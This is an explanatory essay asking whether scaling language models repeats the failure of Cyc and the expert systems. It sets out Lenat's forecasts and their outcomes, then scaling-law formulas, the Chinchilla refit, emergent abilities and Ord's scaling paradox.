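# Language model scaling compared with earlier AI bets that failed

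## The argument from past failures

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of human writing. ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. One way companies have improved them is to make them bigger and train them on more text with more computation. Many people in the field believe that enough of this scaling will produce general intelligence, meaning competence across the range of mental tasks that people do, including tasks nobody prepared the system for.

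Researchers have held similar beliefs before. The clearest case is Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter human common sense into a computer by hand, one statement at a time, in a logical language. Sceptics say that scaling language models repeats Cyc's mistake on a larger budget. Their opponents say that the two have little in common in the ways that matter. Judging between them requires a rough understanding of how each kind of program works.

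### How an expert system works

Cyc grew out of the expert system, an older kind of program that solves problems in one field by applying if-then rules collected from human experts. Mycin diagnosed blood diseases, Prospector looked for deposits of valuable metals, and R1 configured Digital Equipment Corporation's minicomputers. Each had a knowledge base, which held the rules, and an inference engine, a general program that applied the rules and contained nothing specific to the field. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), a history of the expert systems boom, treats this separation as a key feature of the design.

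*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) gives an example of a rule: if a patient has excess bilirubin (a pigment in the blood), the patient will be unusually pale. If a doctor enters that a patient is very pale, the engine stores this fact in short-term memory, searches the knowledge base for a rule that mentions pallor, finds this one, and offers excess bilirubin as a possible cause. The new hypothesis can then trigger other rules. Engines could use forward chaining, which starts from the known facts and derives what follows from them, or backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for facts that would support it.

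Everything such a program can do about medicine is in its rules, so making it more capable means writing more of them. This turned out to be slow, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. A specialist called a knowledge engineer had to define each relationship by hand and think through how the engine would use it, and Dhar reports that these collaborations with experts could take years or even decades. Companies that sold "shells", expert systems with an engine but an empty knowledge base, faced this problem too. Senator recounts that customers wanted systems already filled with knowledge about their own business, because filling them was the main expense.

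The other weakness was brittleness, a tendency to fail sharply and without warning on problems at or beyond the edge of what a system was built for. As the boom was collapsing, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988), in *AI: great expectations*, blamed representations so simple that programs broke when they met situations outside their narrow rules. He added that broadening those rules had proved "frustratingly difficult". One difficulty is that somebody has to think of each exception in advance. For example, a patient who is pale because of stage make-up sets off the bilirubin rule like any other pale patient, unless there is a rule about make-up.

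### How a language model is made

A language model's knowledge is in its parameters, not in rules that people wrote. Parameters are adjustable numbers, and Brooks (2026) puts their count in the hundreds of billions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. They start out more or less random, and training sets their values.

The first stage is pretraining. Software splits a huge body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In a debate covered by the technology news site The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun put the training text of one model at roughly 30 trillion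 words, which would take a person half a million years to read.

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 2.30 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. Averaging this over a large sample gives one number for the whole model, and lower is better. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and it grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the model's size, its data or its compute.

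Dhar uses a pair of sentences to show how learning to predict words could teach a program about other things. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet," "it" refers to the road, but if "wet" is replaced with "tired," "it" refers to the chicken. To predict well how text continues after each sentence, a program has to work out what "it" refers to, which takes some knowledge of roads and chickens.

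Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. In an interview (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*), LeCun explains that the model produces many answers, which people rate or, for programs and mathematical proofs, a computer checks. He says the system then changes the model's parameters to favour the good answers. A finished model can also use extra computation, called inference compute, to reason at length before answering a hard question.

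### What counts as a scaling bet

A scaling bet has three parts: an existing method, an input to increase, and the promise that enough of the input will produce general ability. For language models, the method is training neural networks, the inputs are data, parameters and compute, and the promise is general intelligence. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (May 2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen put the idea bluntly, describing intelligence as "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at sufficient scale.

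A scaling bet must have all three parts. A company that buys more computers to serve more customers is not making one, because it promises no general ability. LeCun is not making one either. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks a new kind of architecture has to come first.

Sceptics usually cite three earlier cases. Early logic-based AI, which followed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, tried to produce intelligence through formal logic. According to Senator, it could not scale to real problems or represent their richness. Expert systems were the commercial hope of the 1980s, but they lost their backers when firms found them brittle and expensive to build and maintain. Cyc extended the use of hand-entered knowledge from single fields to general common sense, and it fell short of its designers' forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*,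 a column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh judges that Cyc "served mostly to highlight the limitations of symbolic AI", the tradition based on explicit rules and symbols.

These cases fit the definition to different degrees. Most builders of expert systems promised competence in one field, not the general ability that the third part requires. The logicians of the 1950s and 1960s had grand hopes but no single input that they set out to accumulate. The comparison relies mostly on Cyc because it has all three parts: a settled method, an input that its staff could count (assertions, the single facts and rules in its knowledge base), and general ability as the expected result.

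### The argument in premises

Sceptics seldom lay the argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. Earlier scaling bets failed to reach general intelligence.
2. The scaling of language models resembles those bets in the respects that made them fail.
3. So the scaling of language models will probably fail to reach general intelligence as well.

Few people on either side would dispute the first premise, although three cases make a small sample, and Cyc and the expert systems shared so much of their method that they hardly count as independent trials. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, especially the words "in the respects that made them fail". Without those words, it would also predict failure for technologies that succeeded. Railways and the internet also drew reckless investment, as Haigh's column points out, and many investors lost money even though the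 technologies worked.

This matters because two of the similarities that sceptics cite most often are of that kind. One is commercial excitement. Senator puts investment in expert systems at around $1 billion in 1985 and corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, and counts 264 papers with language models in their titles at the 2025 meeting of a leading AI conference, compared with one in 2022. The other is confident forecasting. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1960 that general-purpose superhuman intelligence would arrive within a decade. The Conversation's *We've been here before* reports that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence by the middle or late 1970s. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would take four or five years.

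Both similarities are real, but Simon's confidence was not why his programs fell short. A run of bad forecasts is a reason to trust the next one less, but it doesn't identify a flaw in the method. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun used the track record to argue that human-like AI is probably harder than people think, because for 70 years "it's always been much harder than we thought" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That is a fair reason to expect delay, but it applies equally to every method, including the one that LeCun's own company has raised over $1 billion to develop.

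The other two alleged likenesses are better candidates because they could be causes of failure. The first is brittleness. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun says that however many questions developers train a model on, a long tail of others remains, and that on one of these a system that had seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". Critics also count hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as true, as a form of brittleness. The second is dependence on a costly input that runs short. The supply of human writing is finite, and LeCun says that paying experts to write example answers for training becomes ridiculously expensive as the range of questions widens. This resembles the dependence of expert systems on knowledge engineers who worked closely with experts.

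The doubters draw different conclusions from this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the most persistent of them, goes furthest. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had already failed and that the field needed new ideas. Brooks thinks intelligence is a vast collection of simpler processes, with no single key, and that researchers must work them out one by one. In comments added in 2025, Brooks remarked that the people behind each new boom still believe they have solved AI for good. Haigh thinks a technology that excels at faking intelligence is unlikely to be the best base for the real thing. Senator draws the parallel with expert systems in the most detail but is also the most guarded about it. He offers it mainly as a lesson in how booms end, and he does not rule out that larger models will reach general intelligence.

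### Differences in degree and differences in kind

Proponents dispute the second premise by arguing that language models differ from earlier projects. Language models follow measured scaling laws, they learn their knowledge, whereas Cyc's staff typed it in, and what they learn on one task helps with others (transfer). These differences may be real without answering the sceptic, since any two projects differ in countless ways. The test is whether a difference removes a cause of the earlier failures, which makes it a difference in kind, or only delays that cause's effect, which makes it a difference in degree.

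An analogy from Brooks makes a good illustration. Brooks compares present-day AI to early aeroplanes and puts human-level intelligence on the Moon, where no improvement to the basic design will take them. An aeroplane cannot get there because its wings need air for lift and its engine needs air to burn fuel, and the air gives out. A stronger engine takes it higher, to meet the same limit later, so that is a difference in degree. Swapping the propeller for a jet is a radical change of machinery, and it is still a difference in degree, because a jet engine breathes air too. A rocket carries its own oxygen and has no need of wings, and there the cause is gone. How new or impressive a change looks is therefore a poor guide to whether it is one of kind. (The rocket may still miss the Moon, of course. It has only got rid of the problem with the air.)

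By this test, learned knowledge has the strongest claim to be a difference in kind. The older programs stalled because people had to write down every rule, and in pretraining nobody does. But people wrote the training text and still rate the answers, so the labour may have moved rather than disappeared. *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the human contribution "relocates" as systems learn more, mostly to places where nobody measures it. The paper leaves open whether the recent acceleration is a change in kind or a change in budget. If the labour has only moved, it could become a bottleneck again later.

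Transfer, if it is broad enough, would remove one cause of brittleness. A rule about bilirubin does not help with a tax return, so the builders of expert systems had to cover each field separately, and the systems failed on problems outside that coverage. Dhar describes a similar limit in the machine learning that came next, where a model trained to predict pneumonia at one hospital would not necessarily work at a nearby one, and sees pretrained models as a break with that pattern. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind who argued against LeCun in the debate that The Decoder covered, pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. LeCun's long tail of failed questions is evidence against broad transfer. The two sides disagree about how far transfer reaches, which can be measured.

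Scaling laws give builders warning of failure, though they do not remove its causes. Builders can estimate beforehand how much a further increase in the input will help, and can see if the returns begin to fall. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you* reconstructs the enthusiasts' case as a chain of premises, the first being that loss will keep falling as compute and data grow. One can accept that premise and still question whether lower loss leads to general intelligence. Marcus raised this objection in 2022, arguing that predicting words is no measure of deep comprehension, and that the laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably did for computer chips. Branwen answered the second argument in a later note, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, by saying that "the curves have not bent".

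The history of failed AI bets can also be used against the sceptics. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that hand-built knowledge has repeatedly lost to computation over 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made early gains by putting their own understanding into programs, then hit a plateau, and then lost to simpler methods that used far more computation for search and learning. On this reading, Cyc failed because it was hand-built, and language models belong with the methods that beat such systems.

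The reply is strong but narrower than it seems. The winning systems in Sutton's examples each succeeded at a single task, so they show that computation beats hand-built knowledge but leave open whether it can reach general intelligence. Sutton also wanted systems that can discover things as people do, rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered, and a model trained on human writing does not fit neatly into either group. In *six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts Sutton among those who have since voiced their own concerns.

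Even completely refuting the second premise would not show that scaling will succeed. LeCun's main objection does not depend on a comparison with Cyc. He argues that predicting the next token works because a vocabulary is finite, while the physical world has no finite list of possible next events. If he is right, language models could avoid every fault that made expert systems fail and still fall short for a different reason.

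## Cyc's forecasts and what came of them

Cyc is the easiest of the earlier bets to check because Lenat kept making forecasts with dates and quantities. He published the first in 1985 and was still making them in the 2010s. His own papers cover the early years well. His company published little in the later years, so Liu pieced together that part of the record from interviews, lectures and deleted web pages in *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project. Liu is openly hostile to Cyc in places, but most of the numbers in the essay come from Lenat or his company.

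### Two programs that ran dry

Lenat came to hand entry after building two programs that he had hoped would make discoveries by themselves. The first was AM (Automated Mathematician), his 1976 doctoral project. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding more. One heuristic was that if a concept had very few examples, a slightly looser version might be more interesting. AM kept a list of possible tasks, scored each for how promising it looked, and took the one with the highest score. Each task could create new concepts and add more tasks to the list. In this way AM reached the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes).

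AM then drifted back to elementary arithmetic and finally stopped, with a warning that no task on its list had a priority above 200. Lenat explained this by estimating that each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so a program with N heuristics would make roughly N interesting discoveries. AM could not invent heuristics, so the ones it started with limited how many discoveries it could make. When Lenat added more heuristics by hand, AM made a few more discoveries and stopped again.

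EURISKO, its successor, looked for new heuristics as well as new concepts. It became famous for designing the fleet that won a 1981 tournament of the space-battle game Traveller. The fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with small missiles, while a typical opponent had about 20 large ships. Another EURISKO design won in 1982 under changed rules. But Lenat had reviewed the program's work every morning, removing bad heuristics and adding good ones, and he credited the first win 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO. Like its predecessor, EURISKO eventually stalled, because it relied on heuristics for finding new heuristics, and those stopped working after a dozen or so uses.

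The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram met Lenat at about this time. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) recalls how hard it was to tell whether an AI demonstration proved something or was "a trivial (if perhaps unwitting) cheat". Lenat came to a similar view of discovery programs, including his own, which he believed ran on the expertise their makers had built into them until it was used up. He thought people avoid this because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge. For example, a doctor stuck on an infection can think of it as an invading army, which may suggest containing it. Lenat concluded that a program would need a similar stock before it could go on learning.

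### Priming the pump

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described how a stock of general knowledge would help expert systems. Suppose a medical expert system has a rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it. The rule fails when the patient lies, misunderstands the question or misremembers. Cyc would have general knowledge about how communication and memory can fail, and could work out these exceptions without anyone listing them.

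This was an answer to brittleness, and the Cyc team stuck to it. Two decades later Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, still blamed the brittleness of expert systems mainly on missing common sense, such as the knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases. (Lenat liked to tell the story of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles.)

Lenat also expected the stock of knowledge to speed up its own growth, in three stages:

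1. People enter knowledge by hand. This is slow at first, because almost every entry needs new concepts. As the knowledge base grows, a new item is more likely to resemble an old one, so staff can copy the old entry and edit the differences. An article on tigers takes little work once lions are in.
2. Cyc starts to read. At first it gets halfway through translating a sentence into its logical language, and a person finishes the job. The more Cyc knows, the more it can translate, and eventually it needs no help.
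3. Once Cyc has caught up with what people have written down, it runs experiments to learn things that nobody knows.

The bet depended on getting from the first stage to the second. Lenat compared this to priming a water pump by pouring in water by hand until the pump can draw its own, and he called the required amount of knowledge a critical mass. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) saw no way around hand entry because reading already takes some knowledge of the world, and "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows". A program that knows nothing therefore can't read, and without reading it has no quick way to learn. Lenat dismissed attempts to skip the manual work as "free-lunch tactics".

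This theory is coherent, and it predicts that at some point Cyc will start to acquire knowledge faster, with less and less human labour for each piece.

### The dates and the numbers

The 1985 plan began with about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. From 1988 to 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the remaining 30,000 or so, mostly by copying and editing. Most articles were one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed a person could enter a paragraph a day, which comes to 30,000 working days, or about 150 person-years. In 1986 Lenat raised the estimate for the whole project to at least 1,000 person-years and thought it would probably take twice that.

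Cyc's target changed early on. The team realised that Cyc needed the knowledge encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as that you have to be awake to eat. Around 1990 the team also replaced the language in which it stored knowledge, because the first one was awkward for things like beliefs and statements about other statements, and staff re-entered the material. Both changes look sensible, but they mean that nobody can judge the encyclopedia plan simply by counting articles.

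The later forecasts are easier to score. The table sets the main ones beside what happened.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 encyclopedia articles, then 30,000 by 1993, for about 150 person-years | The team switched to unwritten common sense; the project took about 2,000 person-years in all | Lenat and colleagues; Liu |
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it | Cyc found a small number of business and government customers | Liu |
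| About 1990 | Reading takes over from hand entry by about 1995 | In 1995 Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years; in 2023 people still checked every new axiom by hand | Lenat; Liu |
| 2001 | With help from internet volunteers, 10 million assertions in 2002 and 100 million by 2007 | About 15 million in 2015 and 30 million by 2022 | Liu |
| 2001 | By 2011 Cyc knows all that humanity knows, and goes on to experiments | Cyc never reached the experimental stage | Liu |

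By the time of Lenat's 1995 paper, about a person-century of work had put roughly a million general assertions into Cyc. A million was also the number he gave for the critical mass, and the first schedule had learning beginning in the mid-1990s. He wrote that the project was "now moving toward the transition point" and that he had very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning in the next ten years. Six years later, Cyc held about 1.5 million assertions. Growth of half a million in six years is hard to reconcile with a system that had begun to learn on its own.

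### A threshold that moved

The forecast could survive this partly because the critical mass had no fixed size. The 1995 paper put it at a million axioms, Lenat's word for the general statements his staff wrote. In 1991 Scientific American reported a break-even level of about 10 million facts. Around 1990 Lenat and his colleague Ramanathan Guha said that Cyc's million assertions amounted to 0.1 per cent of common sense, and that reading would need between 10 and 50 per cent. That would be 100 to 500 million assertions, if their number grows in proportion to the share of common sense they cover. In 2015, when Cyc had 15 million assertions, Lenat said the pump was 95 per cent primed, which implies a threshold just under 16 million.

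Cyc eventually reached 30 million, which exceeded three of these figures but fell far short of the largest. A critic can therefore say that the prediction failed three times, while a defender using the largest figure can say that Cyc never got near the size at which Lenat expected it to work.

Lenat reasonably objected to such counts, and in the 1995 paper he called the exact number of assertions a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, and one rule that two professions are usually unconnected could replace a million separate assertions like "Surgeons are rarely masons". A knowledge base with fewer assertions might therefore contain more knowledge. But his objection also ruled out the figure the project reported most often as a measure of progress, and he offered no other measure of how close Cyc was to being able to read.

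The cost figures are no more encouraging. Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years, and estimates that the number of assertions doubled about every six years. The estimated cost of adding an assertion fell from about 5 dollars in 1990–2010 to about 0.70 dollars after 2015. These figures are rough, since dividing the total cost by the total number of assertions gives nearly 7 dollars each, more than either estimate. The sevenfold fall might not be due to the pump. Liu points out that ordinary practice lowers costs in most industries, and that after 2015 the company was probably adding business rules that its customers had already written down.

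The time needed to enter knowledge depends heavily on the kind of knowledge. Around 1990 the team estimated that it took 80 minutes to work out, enter and test one common-sense rule. For a terrorism database that Cycorp, Lenat's company, built in the 2000s, an intelligence specialist with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, typically facts such as when a group was founded. A fall in the average time per entry may therefore show only that a larger share of the entries were easy facts.

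In 1986, Lenat guessed that Cyc would probably take about 2,000 person-years of work. It received roughly that much, but the self-sustaining learning did not follow, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for the outcome.

### What the project measured

Cyc's builders could say at any time how much knowledge they had entered, but they published very little about what Cyc could do with it, and almost nothing that would let anyone compare its abilities from one year to the next.

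Cyc's original plan was better than its practice. In 1985, Lenat and colleagues listed eight goals, each with a measure of performance. Most of the measures concerned input: how often the language needed extending, how fast staff could add articles, and how many new common-sense concepts an average article required. An average article required dozens of new concepts in 1985, and they expected this to fall to one for every ten articles. They said that if Cyc could not represent one example of every type of article after a few years, it would be time to rethink the entire project. They also planned to write questions that Cyc should be able to answer after each article, and to recheck later that it still could.

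The most direct test of ability in the list was to connect Cyc to other programs, such as expert systems, and see how much they improved. The plan already included a possible explanation if they didn't, which was that Cyc might not yet have passed the "knee of the curve".

That excuse follows from the theory, so it isn't dishonest. Under the theory, reading improves sharply only above a critical mass of knowledge, so poor results at one million assertions are no evidence against success at ten million. To get an early warning, the builders needed to track something that should improve before that point, such as the share of ordinary sentences that Cyc could translate without help, or the human time that each new piece of knowledge took. They needed to measure it the same way every few years and publish the results.

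In *Enabling Agents to Work Together* (1994), Guha and Lenat reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75 per cent of the sentences in the news stories of a typical issue of USA Today. In 2006 Panton, Matuszek and colleagues reported on a system that translated English sentences into Cyc's language. Human reviewers judged about half of the translations correct. Parsing a sentence's grammar is a different task from translating it into logic, so the two figures don't show whether Cyc read better in 2006 than in 1994. Liu found no score for Cyc on any public benchmark, not even one for the ambiguous pronouns that Lenat himself held up as the test of understanding.

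The computer scientist Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus both favour explicit representation of knowledge and wanted Cyc to succeed. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they also complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of its contents, capacities and limitations. Some organisations had evaluated Cyc but kept the results private. Davis and Marcus could not tell what fraction of Cyc dealt with common sense rather than special subjects such as medical records. A year later, Davis suggested that the Cyc team choose any task on which Cyc would do visibly well, because even that would be much better than nothing.

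Without such evidence, outsiders could judge Cyc only by its demonstrations, which may have misled people inside the company too. Former employees wrote on the forum Hacker News that programmers sometimes hand-coded answers to get a demonstration working, and that Lenat believed Cyc had derived them from general principles. Liu calls these stories unverified, and they may be unfair. A published test on questions the programmers had not seen would have shown whether Cyc could derive answers itself.

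Cyc could miss its forecasts for decades without its developers learning whether the theory was wrong or the knowledge base was still too small. The missed dates were the only visible sign of failure, and the natural response under either explanation was to add more assertions.

### The case for Cyc

The best evidence in Cyc's favour comes from the Cleveland Clinic, where from 2007 it helped researchers search records of heart surgery. A researcher typed a request in restricted English, such as one for patients who had received a certain type of replacement valve. Cyc suggested pieces of a formal query, the researcher clicked on the right ones, and Cyc assembled them and found the answer. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, half a per cent of the knowledge base. The knowledge base already contained 95 per cent of the assertions that Cyc used to answer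 questions.

If those figures are right, Cyc's general knowledge could be reused in a field its builders had not prepared it for, as the plan had promised. But the figures are Lenat's own, and they leave out the most important comparison, which is how well a system built only for the clinic would have done without the other 99.5 per cent. One former employee suspected that some of Cycorp's customers would have been better off with such systems. The restricted English and the clicking also show how much of the reading people still had to do.

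Cycorp stayed in business for decades and, by Lenat's account, without debt. Lenat was not always as confident as his dated forecasts suggest. In the 1995 paper he recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had started in 1984 "knowing we had little chance of success" but seeing no alternative. According to PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary circulated on a mailing list for researchers, he knew the work might take decades, perhaps centuries. His candour is to his credit, but these doubts fit poorly with a series of forecasts that put the breakthrough within about ten years.

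Shortly before he died, Lenat made a last case for Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), written with Marcus. They proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could reason in explicit steps that a person can inspect, while language models were fluent but, in their view, shallow and untrustworthy. They conceded that ChatGPT and Google's Bard often understood language better than Cyc, and hoped such models could translate English into Cyc's logical language. In *doug lenat 1950 2023*, Marcus does not expect Cyc to be a drop-in replacement for language models, but holds that what Lenat attempted, getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, "still must be done".

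The proposal may be good, but it fits poorly with Cyc's original plan. For decades Lenat had maintained that no program could learn to read without a large store of hand-entered knowledge, and that training neural networks from scratch was another attempt to avoid the work of entering it. Now he was proposing that such a network do Cyc's reading. Liu sees something close to a contradiction. If translating English into logic takes common sense, then the networks must have acquired some without anyone entering it by hand. If it doesn't, a shortage of common sense can't be what kept Cyc from reading. Lenat and Marcus could answer that a translator need not understand everything, as long as Cyc can catch its mistakes. The hand-built knowledge would then be used to check what another system has learned, which is a much smaller role than it had in 1985.

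## Scaling laws and what they predict

Cyc's builders could count its assertions but had no measure of how close it was to being able to read. Companies that train language models can track loss, a measure of the model's error in predicting text, which falls along a smooth curve as models and their training data grow. Loss is measured the same way for small and large models, so companies can fit the curve to small ones and estimate the loss of a much larger one.

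### The formula

The usual form of the curve is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants. Researchers find them by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and choosing the values that best fit the results.

E is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what follows "My sister's name is", however much they have read. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little training text. Both terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents a and b determine how fast. If a is 0.35, for example, ten times as many parameters divide the size term by 10^0.35, or about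 2.2.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI made these curves famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their simplest formulas had no floor E. They concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models, so a builder with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with earlier work on scaling. They trained over 400 models, fitted a formula that included a minimum error scaling can't remove, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. They compared it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took about the same compute to train but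 had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests, including a broad set of exam questions called MMLU, where it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60.

Their published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from one of the original paper's graphs and found that these constants fitted them poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

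### A worked example

For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the refitted constants give a size term of 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478, or 0.081, and a data term of 2,085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658, or 0.075. Adding the floor gives a loss of about 1.974. With ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens, the terms fall to 0.037 and 0.032, and the loss falls to 1.886.

The table extends this in both directions. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so each row takes about a hundred times as much compute as the one above it. The last column converts the loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens that actually come next.

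| Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.1733 | | 11.4% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9739 | 0.1994 | 13.9% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.8862 | 0.0877 | 15.2% |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.8476 | 0.0386 | 15.8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.8172 | 0.0304 | 16.2% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute yields less than half the improvement of the one before. The formula's predictions also depend on having enough text, and there may not be enough human writing for the lower rows.

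The floor is the least certain number here, because nobody has trained a model close to it. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the 700-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of 1.814, which is below the floor in the refit. Two fits to largely the same data can predict similar losses for models of the size already built but different floors. The constants are also specific to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so they would be different for another company's models.

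### A forecast made in advance

The best example of such a curve predicting the result of an expensive training run is OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI says that shortly after training began, it predicted the finished model's loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data. It did this by fitting a curve to smaller models trained by the same method, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the final loss almost exactly on the curve.

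OpenAI published its prediction of GPT-4's loss only after training the model, and it withheld the model's size, data and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit. Even so, correctly extrapolating by a factor of ten thousand in compute is impressive, and nothing in Cyc's history compares with it.

Nobody could test Lenat's claim about a critical mass of knowledge until Cyc had passed it, whereas a scaling law predicts the loss of every model along the way. If the loss of a model ten times larger doesn't match the prediction, its builders know as soon as training ends, before they pay for one a hundred times larger. The same kind of experiment can also expose errors in the law itself. Kaplan and colleagues gave poor advice about how to divide compute between model size and training data, and DeepMind corrected it this way within about two years.

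These predictions are only about loss, though. Predicting that general intelligence will appear once the loss is low enough, without saying how low, is much like Lenat's prediction.

### From loss to ability

Marcus complains that scaling laws are mere observations, unlike the law of gravity. In support, he quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said in December 2024 that they are "not physical laws" and that some scepticism about them is healthy. They are right, because a fit that held over a factor of ten thousand in compute may fail over the next factor of ten thousand. But builders don't have to trust the curve blindly, since they can check it at each step.

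His other complaint, that predicting words is a poor measure of comprehension, is stronger. Even Gwern, who expects scaling to work, gives a reason to think loss is a coarse guide to what a model can do. Knowing facts lowers the loss a great deal because facts come up constantly in text, while reasoning correctly or following instructions only occasionally helps predict the next token. In a page of worked arithmetic, for instance, most tokens are routine wording and only a few depend on getting the sum right, so a model could learn to calculate and its average loss would fall very little.

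This cuts both ways. A small fall in loss may conceal a large gain in reasoning, or it may come entirely from better trivia.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases in which an ability seems to appear suddenly as models get larger. On one set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy then jumped at about 13 billion parameters. If abilities behave like this, they can't be predicted from a smooth loss curve.

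Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in ability come largely from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 70 per cent, the whole answer is right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit this rises to 11 per cent, at 90 per cent to 35 per cent, and at 95 per cent to 60 per cent. The underlying skill improves steadily, while the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit, most of the suddenness disappeared. They could also produce apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

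This probably explains many of the published cases, but the jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. In practice, a builder has to find the smoothly improving measure before the jump happens, which is much harder than finding it afterwards.

OpenAI had some success predicting GPT-4's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. It predicted the pass rate on most of a set of programming problems, but it left out the 15 hardest, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a task on which larger models had been getting steadily worse. The model had to judge whether a bet had been sensible given the odds, ignoring how it turned out. GPT-4 did very well, which extrapolation from earlier models would not have predicted.

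*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined existing results on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a predictable curve as loss fell on only 39 per cent of them. On the rest, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. Small changes to the set-up, such as which text the researchers used to measure loss, could change the pattern. The models were small by current standards, and larger ones may behave more regularly on tasks that were too hard for these. Even so, predicting a model's loss is generally not enough to predict what the model can do.

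### Ord's scaling paradox

Even if lower loss always brought more ability, achieving it might take too much compute to be worthwhile. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that graphs of scaling usually have logarithmic axes, on which a straight line can hide severe diminishing returns. In one graph from Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

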